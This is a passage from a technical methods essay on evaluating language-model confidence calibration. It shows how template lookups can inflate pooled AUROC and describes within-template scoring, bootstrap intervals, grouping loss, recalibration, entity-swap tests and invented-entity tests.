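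The probe's lead over the encoder is larger in the second row, but it is a similar share of the maximum possible lead. When the encoder scores 82.61, the probe can lead by at most 17.39 points, and its actual lead is 35% of that. When the encoder scores 57.55, the maximum is 42.45 points, and the probe's lead is 30% of that. The figures therefore don't really support Seo and colleagues' interpretation that the probe uses the model's own information more when shortcuts are less useful. The two rows also use different test questions, so part of the change may come from the questions themselves.

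The choice of metric also matters, because a constant prediction can beat a trained baseline on accuracy. On unseen relations, the encoder predicted correctness with 55.1% accuracy, while always predicting "correct" would have scored 60.5%. The probe scored 66.8%, which is 11.7 points above the encoder but only 6.4 above the constant prediction. The simpler baseline is the right comparison when it outperforms the more elaborate one.

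### The contributions don't add up

The subtraction assumes that information from the question and from the model each contribute a separate amount to the score. This assumption can fail, as in the earlier example of 100 capitals and 100 birthplaces. The lookup gives 80% for capitals and 20% for birthplaces, and its pooled AUROC is 0.80.

Suppose the model also has an internal signal that marks 80 capital questions and 20 birthplace questions as "known" and the other 100 questions as "unknown". The model answers 92 of the known questions correctly and 8 of the unknown ones. This signal alone has an AUROC of 0.92. Combining it with the relation gives the same example's entity predictor, which has an AUROC of 0.94.

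| Information used | AUROC | Lead over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Relation only | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Known or unknown only | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.44 |

The two separate leads add up to 0.72, but the combined lead is only 0.44. Subtracting the relation's score from the combined score leaves 0.14 for the internal signal, a third of its lead when used alone. The relation and the internal signal overlap because the model has learned more capitals than birthplaces, so the relation already provides some of the information in the signal.

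Seo and colleagues present AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method for dividing a result among the things that produced it. A full Shapley value averages over every order of adding the contributions, which in the example would assign 0.28 to the internal signal and 0.16 to the relation. AQE uses only one order, with the question first, so it counts all the overlap as question-side information. The 6.15 points for ParaRel are therefore best read as what the hidden state added to what the encoder could already predict, not as a measure of how much information the model has about its own answers.

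### What an encoder can learn from a name

AQE also assumes that the encoder captures the same question-side information as the larger model but stores almost no facts of its own, and either part of this assumption could be wrong.

If the encoder is too weak, the model looks more self-aware than it is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a model that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. A probe of its hidden states early in the response predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.758. A baseline that used surface features of the text reached only 0.515, but a classifier based on the words in the prompt and the start of the response reached 0.641, which cut the probe's lead by about half. The paper concludes that hidden states don't predict correctness better than every classifier that uses the visible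 text when the comparison is across questions.

An encoder that picks up too much can make a model look as if it uses a template lookup when it doesn't. Names can reveal a person's origin, and a sentence encoder trained on a lot of text may also represent famous names differently from obscure ones. Both could help it predict whether LLaMA has a fact. A model whose confidence does no better than the encoder might therefore be giving higher confidence for well-known names, which depends on the entity even though an outsider could do the same. The difference between the encoder and the template average roughly shows how much the name and other details of the question contribute.

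A larger encoder can also contain the facts themselves. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes on one model's hidden state to predict whether another would be right. For two of the three models, these probes predicted correctness on factual questions about as well as probes of the model's own state. This is probably because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the questions, so signs that one would succeed usually applied to the other.

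Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the probe of the model's own state was now better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%, but it had no advantage in mathematics. This is decent evidence that models have some private information about which facts they know.

However, the comparison somewhat favours the model's own probe. If the other model's state contains signs of its own success, those signs will mislead a probe reading that state on questions where the two models disagree. The same bias should have applied in mathematics, where no gap appeared, so it probably doesn't fully explain the gap elsewhere.

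Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues provide evidence that bears more directly on template lookup. For each of six models, they trained a simple probe on general trivia questions and compared it with classifiers that used only an embedding of the question. The embeddings came from an OpenAI encoder much larger than sBERT. On new trivia questions, the best of these classifiers did slightly better than the probe. They then tested both on sets of questions that all had the same form, such as which country a city is in or when a notable person was born. A template lookup would score 50 on such a set. The probe beat the best alternative by 5 to 18 points on the cities and by 10 to 22 on the people.

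The questions within each set all had the same form, so the probe must have picked up something that varied between entities. But the classifiers were trained only on trivia questions. If they had also been trained on questions about cities, they might have learned that models usually locate British towns correctly, and the probe might have outperformed them by less.

A trained language model can be an even stronger reader. In one setting of *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a language model learns from past results to predict whether another model will answer correctly, given that model's name and the question. Ashuach and colleagues report that predictors trained on such records do about as well as probes of the model itself. Beating a baseline therefore shows only that a result exceeds what readers up to that strength can predict, so a report on a fine-tuned model should specify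 the baseline's encoder and the data used to train its classifier.

### Applying the baselines to stated confidence

The results above come from probes of hidden states. Earlier comparisons showed that the confidence a model states in writing can be less informative than a probe, so it needs a separate test.

Seo and colleagues don't calculate AQE differences for confidence scores because they expect a single number to carry little information about the question. That may be reasonable for the raw probability of an answer token, but it is wrong for a template lookup, whose confidence is a single number derived entirely from the question.

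A developer can apply the method as follows:

1. Ask the fine-tuned model questions that were not in its training data. Record the template, the answer, whether it is right and the stated confidence.
2. Divide the questions into three parts so that no entity appears in more than one.
3. On the first part, train each baseline to predict whether the model's answer is right.
4. On the second part, fit one logistic regression that predicts correctness from the baseline's forecast alone, and another that also uses the stated confidence.
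5. On the third part, compare the AUROC and Brier score of the two regressions, with a confidence interval for the difference.

The last comparison is more informative than checking whether the stated confidence outperforms the encoder. A model's stated confidence might reflect which people the model can identify but be a poor guide to which relations are hard. Its pooled AUROC could then be lower than the encoder's, even though it adds information the encoder lacks.

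Seo and colleagues, for example, told LLaMA-3-8B to answer in one word and used the probabilities of the first word as its confidence. On familiar ParaRel relations, this confidence score had an AUROC of 69.23, far below the encoder's 82.61. On new relations, its AUROC was 73.12, higher than both the encoder's and the probe's.

If the second regression is better when the baseline is the template average, the confidence contains useful information beyond the template. If it is also better when the baseline is the encoder, that information probably can't be obtained from the question alone. If neither comparison shows an improvement, the test didn't detect any added information in the confidence, but it may have had too few questions to do so.

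The baseline should get the same text as the model. When the model states its confidence after answering, the encoder also needs to see the answer, which may give clues. Such clues can be strong. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that on HaluEval, a common test for detecting false answers, a score based only on the overlap in wording between the false answer and the reference answer reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to any model.

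The template baseline can also predict the confidence itself, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Calculate what share of the variance in stated confidence comes from differences between templates:

share = Σ_r (n_r / N) (p̄_r − p̄)² / Var(p)

Here p̄_r is the mean confidence on template r, p̄ is the overall mean, and Var(p) is the variance of confidence over all N questions. A lookup has a share of 100%. In the example, the entity predictor has a share of 50%. A low share rules out a complete lookup if the model's output is deterministic. It doesn't show that the variation is useful, since random noise would lower the share as well. (If the model gives the same confidence to every question, the variance is zero and the share is undefined.)

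### Separating the questions a lookup gets wrong

An average over all questions can hide a shortcut because the shortcut works on most of them. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, divided reading-comprehension tests into shortcut examples, which a given shortcut solves, and anti-shortcut examples, which it doesn't. One shortcut was to look for the answer in the first sentence of the passage. Models trained only on examples that a shortcut could solve scored clearly higher on the shortcut examples than on the anti-shortcut examples.

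Shinoda and colleagues used fixed rules to sort the questions into groups. A common alternative is to train a model on part of the input and group the questions by whether it answers them correctly, but the groups then depend on the choice of model and its random seed. The template average is like a fixed rule because anyone with the same training file gets the same prediction for each template.

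For answers, the first group contains the questions where the template's most frequent training answer is correct, and the second contains the rest. Zhong and colleagues used a broader version of this split for LAMA, counting a fact as easy if the classifier based on names predicted it correctly, or if a BERT with random weights or random word representations predicted it correctly after fine-tuning.

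| How the prompt was chosen | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 11.1 points overall. Its lead was 26.7 points on the easy questions and only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of the gain was on facts that could be predicted from the training data. OptiPrompt gained on both groups. Zhong and colleagues warn that the division doesn't show how a model produced any one answer. The model may have recalled an easy fact rather than guessed it, and a better classifier might have guessed some of the hard ones.

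For confidence, the lookup instead counts as right if it gives more than 50% to a correct answer or less than 50% to a wrong one. In the example, it is right about the 80 correct capitals and the 80 wrong birthplaces. It is wrong about the 20 wrong capitals and the 20 correct birthplaces, including Gould's.

| Predictor | Brier, lookup right | Brier, lookup wrong | AUROC, lookup right | AUROC, lookup wrong |
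|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lookup | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |
| Entity | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.998 | 0.64 |

The lookup and the entity predictor are almost indistinguishable on the first 160 questions but differ greatly on the other 40, where the lookup assigns higher confidence to every wrong answer than to any right one.

Results for the second group should always be reported with those for the first, because the constant beats the lookup on the second group despite being worse overall. The rule also selects questions by their outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated model will look miscalibrated in this group, and a model with only weak information about each entity can have an AUROC close to zero. There is therefore no fixed passing score, and ECE means little here. The model's score should be compared with the lookup's score on the same questions, or with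 the score of another version of the model that gives the same answers. If the answers differ, questions move between groups and the scores are no longer comparable. Scoring confidence within a single template avoids the selection by outcome.

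## Scoring confidence within a single template

A template lookup gives every question in a template the same confidence, so it can't rank answers within that template. Pooled scores hide this. In the example of 100 capitals and 100 birthplaces, the lookup still has a pooled AUROC of 0.80. AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one. The model gets 100 of its 200 answers right, so there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. Each pair scores one point if the right answer has the higher confidence, and half a point if the two are tied.

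| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Lookup's points | Entity predictor's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Capital | 1,600 | 800 | 1,400 |
| Capital | Birthplace | 6,400 | 6,400 | 6,384 |
| Birthplace | Capital | 400 | 0 | 256 |
| Birthplace | Birthplace | 1,600 | 800 | 1,400 |
| All | All | 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,440 |

The lookup gets 6,400 of its 8,000 points from pairs in which it gives a right answer about a capital more confidence than a wrong answer about a birthplace. Within each relation it gives every answer the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 800 / 1,600 = 0.50. The entity predictor has a pooled AUROC of 0.944 and an AUROC of 1,400 / 1,600 = 0.875 within each relation. The two predictors therefore differ by 0.14 in pooled AUROC and by 0.375 within each relation.

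Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled score according to whether the two answers in a pair belong to the same group:

AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same group, which is 3,200 / 10,000 = 0.32 in the example. The share falls quickly as a test covers more relations. With 40 relations of equal size, it is at most 1/40, so raising the within-template score from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the pooled score by at most 0.01.

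Bulut's groups were repeated attempts at the same mathematical problem. A probe that read a model's internal state after only four tokens predicted whether an attempt would succeed, with a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Among attempts at the same problem, its AUROC was 0.496, measured only on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. The probe's predictions mostly reflected how hard each problem was, much as a lookup reflects how hard each relation is.

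Stated confidence can also score lower within groups of questions than on the pooled set. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) tested models that accept text, images, audio and video on a four-part benchmark. When one model was asked to judge its own answers, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.698 on the pooled questions but averaged only 0.656 within the four parts. A rival method scored 0.650 pooled and 0.660 within the parts, so the order of the two methods reversed, though the gap within the parts was only 0.004. The parts are much broader than templates, so scores within them could still reflect differences between kinds of question.

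### Calculating the score

The calculation needs only a record of each question's template, whether the answer was right, and the stated confidence.

1. Group the questions by relation. If a relation has several wordings, give each wording its own group, or a model that reacts to the wording may seem to react to the entity.
2. Set aside groups with almost no right answers or almost no wrong ones.
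3. Calculate AUROC in each remaining group, counting ties as half.
4. Average the results, and state the weights.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for repeated responses to the same question. It weights every question equally and excludes those with all right or all wrong responses, because AUROC is undefined without both.

A stricter cut-off makes sense for templates, because with 97 right answers and 3 wrong ones, the AUROC depends almost entirely on the confidence of those 3. Requiring at least ten right and ten wrong answers per template is a reasonable working rule, though no standard exists. The developer should fix the rule before looking at the scores and report how many templates it removed, since these may include the relations the model knows best.

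The choice of weights can change the conclusion. Suppose a template with 250 right and 250 wrong answers has an AUROC of 0.5, and another with 90 right and 10 wrong has 0.9. The average is 0.70 with equal weights, 0.57 when weighted by the number of questions, and 0.51 when weighted by the number of pairs, because the larger template has 62,500 of the 63,400 pairs. Equal weights are suited to estimating how many relations have the problem. Pair weights give the within-group term in Bulut's formula and make the average less sensitive to small, noisy groups.

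Bulut also warns against building the lookup baseline by setting each answer's confidence to the accuracy of all the other answers in its group. For the capitals, this gives each right answer a confidence of 79/99 and each wrong answer 80/99, because leaving out a wrong answer raises the accuracy of the rest. Every wrong answer then ranks above every right one, so the within-template AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. Computing the group accuracies from separate data avoids the problem.

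### Variance share and distinct values

The share of confidence variance that templates explain, introduced in the previous section, is useful alongside this score. It is 1.0 for the lookup and 0.5 for the entity predictor.

Counting the distinct confidence values in each template is even simpler. The lookup has one per template and the entity predictor has two. But a count above one doesn't mean much by itself, because a few stray values can raise it. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on 97 of the 100 capital questions and 20% on the other 3, which it gets wrong. Its AUROC on capitals is 0.575, but on the 97 questions its confidence is as uninformative as the lookup's.

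*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.68 for small models that gave their maximum confidence almost every time. All of the discrimination came from the 3% to 13% of answers with some other value. The share of answers with the most common value is therefore worth reporting next to the count.

A low variance share with a within-template AUROC near 0.5 means confidence varies between entities but doesn't follow correctness. Part of that variation may be sampling noise. Asking the same question several times shows how much confidence changes when the entity stays fixed. Wang and colleagues count distinct confidence values over repeated responses to one question to see how widely a model explores during training. Their count can be high for a lookup that samples its confidence at random, so it doesn't replace a count across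 entities.

### How many questions a template needs

A within-template score relies on far fewer answers than a pooled one. If the confidence has no relation to correctness and no two answers tie, the standard error of the AUROC is

SE = √((n⁺ + n⁻ + 1) / (12 n⁺ n⁻))

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. The formula comes from the Mann–Whitney test, which counts the same pairs.

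| Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard error at 0.5 | Range that covers 95% of chance results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

With 100 questions about capitals, chance could easily produce an AUROC of 0.6, so the test can't distinguish it from 0.5, but with 500 questions it can. For an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.6, a developer needs about 400 questions at this accuracy, or about 260 if half the answers are right. Ties make the standard error smaller, and a lookup that always writes the same number for a template scores exactly 0.5 at any sample size. The sample size calculation matters for models whose confidence varies a little.

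Averaging over templates greatly reduces the standard error. If a test has 40 templates with 100 questions each, the model answers 80 of each 100 correctly, and no entity appears twice, the standard error falls from 0.07 for a single template to 0.07 / √40, or about 0.01, for the average. The developer can then say with some assurance whether the model discriminates within templates in general, but not which templates it fails on, because about two of the 40 would fall outside the 95% range by chance alone.

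The formula also assumes independent answers, and they often aren't. Gould may appear under birthplace, instrument and occupation, and if the model confuses him with someone else, all three answers may be wrong together. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples entities:

1. Draw entities at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test.
2. Take all the questions about each drawn entity, repeating them if the entity came up more than once.
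3. Recalculate the AUROC of each template and the weighted average.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

To compare two versions of a model, the developer should use the same draws for both and report the interval for the difference. The same questions tend to be hard for both versions, so the difference can be clear even when their separate intervals overlap.

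Resampling the wrong unit can make a result look far too precise. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) reports AUROC for a test of which books a model had seen in training. Its intervals were very wide when the bootstrap resampled whole books, but much narrower when it pooled paragraphs from all the books. Rerunning an evaluation is no substitute for resampling the right unit. For the self-judged confidence mentioned earlier, Ghinassi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.005 over 100 reruns with different data splits, while a bootstrap over questions gave an interval from 0.675 to 0.712.

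The upper end of the interval is more useful than whether the interval includes 0.5, because it limits how much information the confidence could carry. An interval from 0.45 to 0.62 includes 0.5 but still allows moderate discrimination, so it doesn't prove that the model uses a lookup. Bulut's probe had an upper limit of 0.527 or 0.562, depending on the weights, which allows only a small average effect.

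### Grouping loss

AUROC measures only ranking. Grouping loss, introduced earlier, measures how much the true probability of being correct varies among answers given the same confidence, in the units of the Brier score. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) develops a way to estimate it for neural networks.

Let S be the stated confidence and Q the true chance that an answer is right, given everything one could know about the question. For the Brier score,

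Brier = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

grouping loss = E[Var(Q | S)]

Calibration loss is the reliability term from the earlier split of the Brier score. Grouping loss is the variance in the true chance of being correct among answers with the same confidence. For the lookup, this variance is 0.09.

Nobody knows Q for a real question, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the loss. They take answers with the same confidence, group them by some feature of the input, and measure how much accuracy varies between the groups. Suppose the model gets 45 of 50 well-known capitals right and 35 of 50 lesser-known ones. The accuracies are 90% and 70%, each 10 points from the average, so the bound is 0.1² = 0.01. That is only a ninth of the true loss, because fame is a poor guide here to which capitals the model knows, and a better grouping would give a higher bound.

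Two errors raise the estimate. Small groups differ by chance, so dividing the 100 capitals into eight groups at random would give a value of about 0.011 on average. Rounding confidence into wide bins also raises the estimate, because answers with different confidence levels are then counted as having the same one. Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct for both errors.

### What recalibration leaves behind

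The usual repair for bad confidence values is recalibration, which replaces each value with the accuracy observed at that value and leaves the model unchanged. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time. All of its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Anyone who knew this could predict every error, but a formula that uses only the confidence value gives the same result for every question. The lookup has the same problem within each template. Its values already match the accuracy of each relation, so recalibration would not change them.

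Chen and colleagues measured this in 2024 with models that are now old. They used YAGO, a public knowledge graph, to write roughly 10,000 template questions for each of three relations: a person's birth date, a company's founder and a song's composer. They also recorded features of the entities, such as nationality and popularity, and measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia links to the entity's page. The models were more overconfident about obscure entities than about popular ones.

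They then tried two repairs. The standard one, isotonic regression, fits a single curve from confidence to accuracy that never goes down. Their own method uses a decision tree to sort the questions into eight subgroups by the model's internal representation of each question, then fits a separate curve in each subgroup. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B on the composer relation, with two sources of confidence.

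| Source of confidence | Score (lower is better) | Before | One curve | A curve per subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among sampled answers | Brier | 24.17 | 20.27 | 18.98 |
| | Calibration loss | 3.84 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| | Grouping loss | 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.0 |
| Stated by the model | Brier | 128.47 | 34.1 | 26.61 |
| | Calibration loss | 94.66 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| | Grouping loss | 9.55 | 9.13 | 0.89 |

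(Chen and colleagues multiply all scores by 100. They also appear to add the squared errors for "right" and "wrong", since some values exceed 100, so a Brier score of 20.27 corresponds to about 0.10 on the scale used elsewhere in this section.)

A single recalibration curve removed nearly all of the calibration loss, but the grouping loss in the agreement scores rose from 0.95 to 1.14. Isotonic regression can cause such a rise by merging neighbouring confidence values, which gives the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. This rise is small and has no confidence interval, so it could also be an estimation error. The safer conclusion is that recalibration corrected confidence on average but left the differences between songs unchanged.

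The results for stated confidence are more relevant to template lookup. All the questions share one template, yet separate curves lowered the Brier score from 34.1 to 26.61. The model's internal representation of the question must therefore have contained information about which songs it would get right that its stated confidence left out. That information could be as simple as a song's language. The model wasn't fine-tuned to state confidence, so these results don't show what such training does.

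### What subgroup recalibration can restore

A lookup's confidence is constant within a template, so recalibration by subgroup gives each subgroup a single value and can restore only the differences between subgroups. Eight subgroups can produce at most eight values for a relation. If the tree happened to separate the 20 people whose birthplaces the model mostly knows from the other 80, the two groups would get 80% and 5%, and the recalibrated lookup would match the entity predictor. If the tree sorted people by nationality instead, Gould would get the average for Canadians.

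The grouping loss of 0.0 in the table is a lower bound, so some loss may remain hidden. It was calculated from subgroups much like those the repair had just corrected. Smaller subgroups would reveal more, but each needs enough labelled answers to estimate its accuracy. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) warns that too fine a division gives poor estimates for this reason. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses a related approach, multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy in many groups that may overlap. Gould, for example, would count among both the Canadians and the pianists.

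Subgroup recalibration also needs the features that define the subgroups for every new question. In Chen and colleagues' method, this requires access to the model's internal state, which many hosted models don't provide. Recalibration also doesn't change the model itself, which still outputs 20% for Gould before a second program replaces the number.

If the model's internal state is available, predicting correctness directly from it may work better than correcting the confidence score. Dey and colleagues trained a predictor on four models' hidden states and answer probabilities, using yes-or-no questions. Its forecasts had a Brier score 0.012 to 0.017 lower (better) than when they were reduced to a single increasing function of the original confidence. If a model answers from the template alone, its confidence is the same for every question in that template, so any such function would also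 give those questions the same score and couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### When 0.5 is not a fault and a higher score is not enough

A within-template AUROC of 0.5 may mean that the model has no information about which entities it gets right. To check, the developer can score another signal from the same model on the same questions. The easiest is agreement among sampled answers. The developer asks each question ten times, counts how many answers match the model's original answer, and calculates the within-template AUROC of that count. If agreement scores 0.75 and stated confidence scores 0.5, the model has usable information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. If both are near 0.5, the relation average may be the best confidence estimate the model can give, although a probe of its internal state could still find usable information.

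Agreement is an imperfect reference. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), the share of three extra answers that supported the original one had an AUROC of 0.77 for a DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet. It was the weakest signal tested, partly because three answers allow only a few different scores. Models also repeated some wrong answers. For four of the nine DeepSeek errors that the paper examined, all three extra answers supported the wrong answer. Ghinassi and colleagues found that on audio questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was more often wrong when its answers agreed.

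A score above 0.5 rules out a pure lookup, but the model may be basing its confidence only on fame. Suppose 25 of the 100 people in the birthplace questions are famous, and the model gets 15 of them right, along with 5 of the 75 obscure people. It gives 60% confidence for every famous person and 10% for everyone else. Of the 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,050 and ties in 500, so the AUROC is (1,050 + 250) / 1,600 = 0.81. Within each group, the AUROC is 0.5. The model would give an obscure poet 10% even if it had the poet's birthplace firmly stored.

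This is the pooling problem again, with fame in place of the relation. It can be detected the same way, by dividing the people in each template into bands by Wikipedia links or page views and calculating AUROC within each band. An AUROC that stays above 0.5 within the bands is better evidence that the confidence follows what the model knows about the individual. This method takes many more questions, because each band must contain enough right and wrong answers. An alternative that needs fewer questions is the question-only encoder from the previous section, which can pick up some of the same cues from a name. Fame is still legitimate evidence, and a confidence that follows it serves the user better than the lookup does.

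## Changing the entity, the wording, the relation and the accuracy level

A developer can find out which part of the question the model reacts to by changing one part at a time. Scores on a fixed test set can show that confidence doesn't follow correctness within a template, but they don't identify the part responsible. The table lists six tests that change one part at a time.

| Test | Construction | Result for a lookup | Result for a model that uses the entity | Main confound |
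|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | One template, known and unknown entities in matched pairs | Same output for both | Higher confidence for the known entity | Known entities are usually more famous |
| Invented entities | One template, made-up names alongside known ones | Same confidence and rate of declining for both | Low confidence or "I don't know" for made-up names only | Made-up names can look odd |
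| Wording | Same entities and relation, several wordings | No variation between entities; a shift with each wording only if the lookup is keyed to words | Confidence varies between entities, in a similar order under every wording | A new wording can change the meaning |
| Unseen relations | Whole relations left out of training | One value for each new relation | Right answers still get more confidence within a new relation | A model may use the entity only for relations it has practised |
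| Accuracy level | One template, groups of entities with different accuracy | Same mean confidence in every group | Mean confidence falls with accuracy | The model may recognise the group and not the entity |
| Activation patching | The entity's internal state copied from one question into another | Confidence stays the same | Confidence moves towards the other question's | The copy may miss the layer or position that matters |

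### Swapping a known entity for an unknown one

For the first test, the developer keeps the template fixed and compares people whose birthplace the model knows with people whose birthplace it doesn't.

1. Sample ten answers from the base model (the model before fine-tuning) to "Where was X born?" for many people.
2. Count a birthplace as known if at least nine answers are right and as unknown if at most one is. Drop everyone in between.
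3. Pair each known person with an unknown one of the same occupation, country and period, whose name has about the same number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads).
4. Ask the fine-tuned model about both people and compare its outputs.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) uses a similar rule for basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counts an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discards the rest. Because this rule sorts entities rather than individual facts, the model may still not know a "known" player's birthplace. To test confidence about birthplaces, it is safer to sample the model's answers to the birthplace question itself.

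The developer should repeat the first step with the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning has made the model forget where Gould was born, low confidence about his birthplace is correct and his pair is no longer a useful test.

The next table shows four invented results for 100 pairs. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model is more confident about the known person, with ties counting half.

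| Model | Known person higher | Tied | Known person lower | Win rate | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 points |
| Lookup with random variation | 40 | 25 | 35 | 0.53 | 1 point |
| Uses the entity slightly | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.6 points |
| Uses the entity | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.80 | 40 points |

A sign test separates the second row from the last two. It drops the ties and calculates how often a fair coin would do as well. With 80 untied pairs, a coin would favour the known person about 40 times, with a standard deviation of √80 / 2 ≈ 4.5, so 70 is far outside the range expected by chance. The second row's 40 out of 75 is well within that range.

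The third row shows why the mean difference matters too. If the model writes 81% for Gould and 80% for an obscure poet, it reacts to the entity, and the sign test will detect this. But a one-point difference doesn't help a reader decide which birthplace to trust.

The developer can use the same pairs to test other outputs. If the model declines to answer for 90 of the known people and 90 of the unknown ones, its refusals don't depend on whether the person is known. When the model does answer, the developer can count the pairs in which it names the same city for both people, and compare that with the number of pairs who were actually born in the same city.

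Fame is harder to control for than name length or origin, because the facts models learn are mostly about famous people. A stricter test pairs two people with similar Wikipedia page views, one whose birthplace the model has learned and one whose birthplace it hasn't. Such pairs are rarer, but fame alone can't explain a high win rate on them.

### What relation extraction can teach about swaps

Researchers have used entity swaps for years in relation extraction, where a model reads a sentence and names the relation between two entities in it. Models there can take the opposite shortcut and guess the relation from the entities instead of the sentence. Given only the names "American Association of University Women" and "Willingboro Chapter", the model LUKE predicted the relation "members". A good relation-extraction model should therefore give the same output after a swap, whereas good confidence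 estimates should often change.

Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, swapped names in the test set of TACRED, a standard collection of labelled sentences. They first removed sentences with wrong entity labels, which they found in more than 10% of the test set. They then replaced people only with people and organisations only with organisations, drawing at random from 902,007 personal names and 24,933 organisation names, mostly from Wikipedia.

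When entity names were swapped, LUKE's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 72.7 to 45.0, a drop of 38% (the paper prints 44%). Another model, IRE, fell from 74.6 to 49.3. A control version of LUKE, trained with each entity's type, such as "person", in place of its name, scored 44.9 before the swap and 45.9 after it. Little change was expected, because the names weren't in its input. A developer testing confidence can also use a model with masked names to check that the swap changed only the name.

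The type constraint and the check on labels are worth copying, but the method of choosing replacements isn't. It kept drawing new names for every sentence the model still got right, for up to 200 rounds. The drop therefore shows how often at least one of many replacements breaks a prediction, which is a much harsher standard than the effect of a typical replacement. In a test for template lookup, such a search would mislead in the opposite direction. A lookup whose confidence varies at random would eventually give some partner a different number, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it uses the entity. It is better to fix one partner for each person before looking at any outputs.

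Matching entities by type alone is also too loose. In one sentence about a father and son with the same surname, the new names were "Aaron Morgan" and "Ángel Guillermo Heredia Hernández". A model might react to such a mismatch regardless of what it knows about the people, so the pairs above also match on country and name length.

### Invented entities

An invented person has no birthplace for the model to know, so the developer doesn't have to estimate what the model has learned. A model that uses the entity should decline or state low confidence, while one that answers from the question template will respond as it would for a real person.

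*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment. Its test, SyntHal, covers 15 relations, with one template and 200 made-up subjects for each, for a total of 3,000 questions such as "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" Lu, Liu and colleagues put these to four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and counted any specific answer as a hallucination. Another language model sorted the responses into hallucinations and refusals, and its labels matched human labels on all 200 responses in a random sample.

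The share of questions that got an invented answer differed a lot between relations, and Lu and colleagues wanted to predict which relations would be worst. For each relation, they took real examples and fitted a linear map from the model's internal representation of the subject, s, to its representation of the answer, o:

ô = W s + b

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject in the relation. They then measured, on examples left out of the fit, how much closer in direction the mapped vector was to the true answer than the subject's own vector was:

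Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

A high value means the map fits well. The value was 0.94 for a landmark's country and 0.62 for a company's chief executive. The four models tended to invent answers more often for relations with high values, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a well-fitting map lets a model produce a plausible answer for any subject, including one that doesn't exist. This hypothesis is reasonable, but they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and each correlation rests on only 15 relations. For Gemma-7B, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.95. The number of possible answers could also explain part of the pattern, because there are far fewer countries than chief executives. When they controlled for the effective number of answers, the link stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant,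 although it remained significant under their five other controls of this kind.

The results also don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the base version of Llama-3.1-8B already showed the dependence on the relation. Its correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning was associated with a rise in refusals from 34% to 80% of questions.

A template lookup is the special case of a linear map where W = 0, so every subject gets the answer b. Δcos can't distinguish a lookup from a map that uses the subject, because a constant vector can also be closer to the answers than the subject is, especially if the answers resemble one another. They also found that, on real subjects, always choosing the model's most frequent first token for the relation matched the model about 20% of the time, while the fitted maps matched it 53% to 56% of the time.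 The maps therefore clearly used the entity for real subjects, but nobody has shown whether they describe what the models do with invented subjects.

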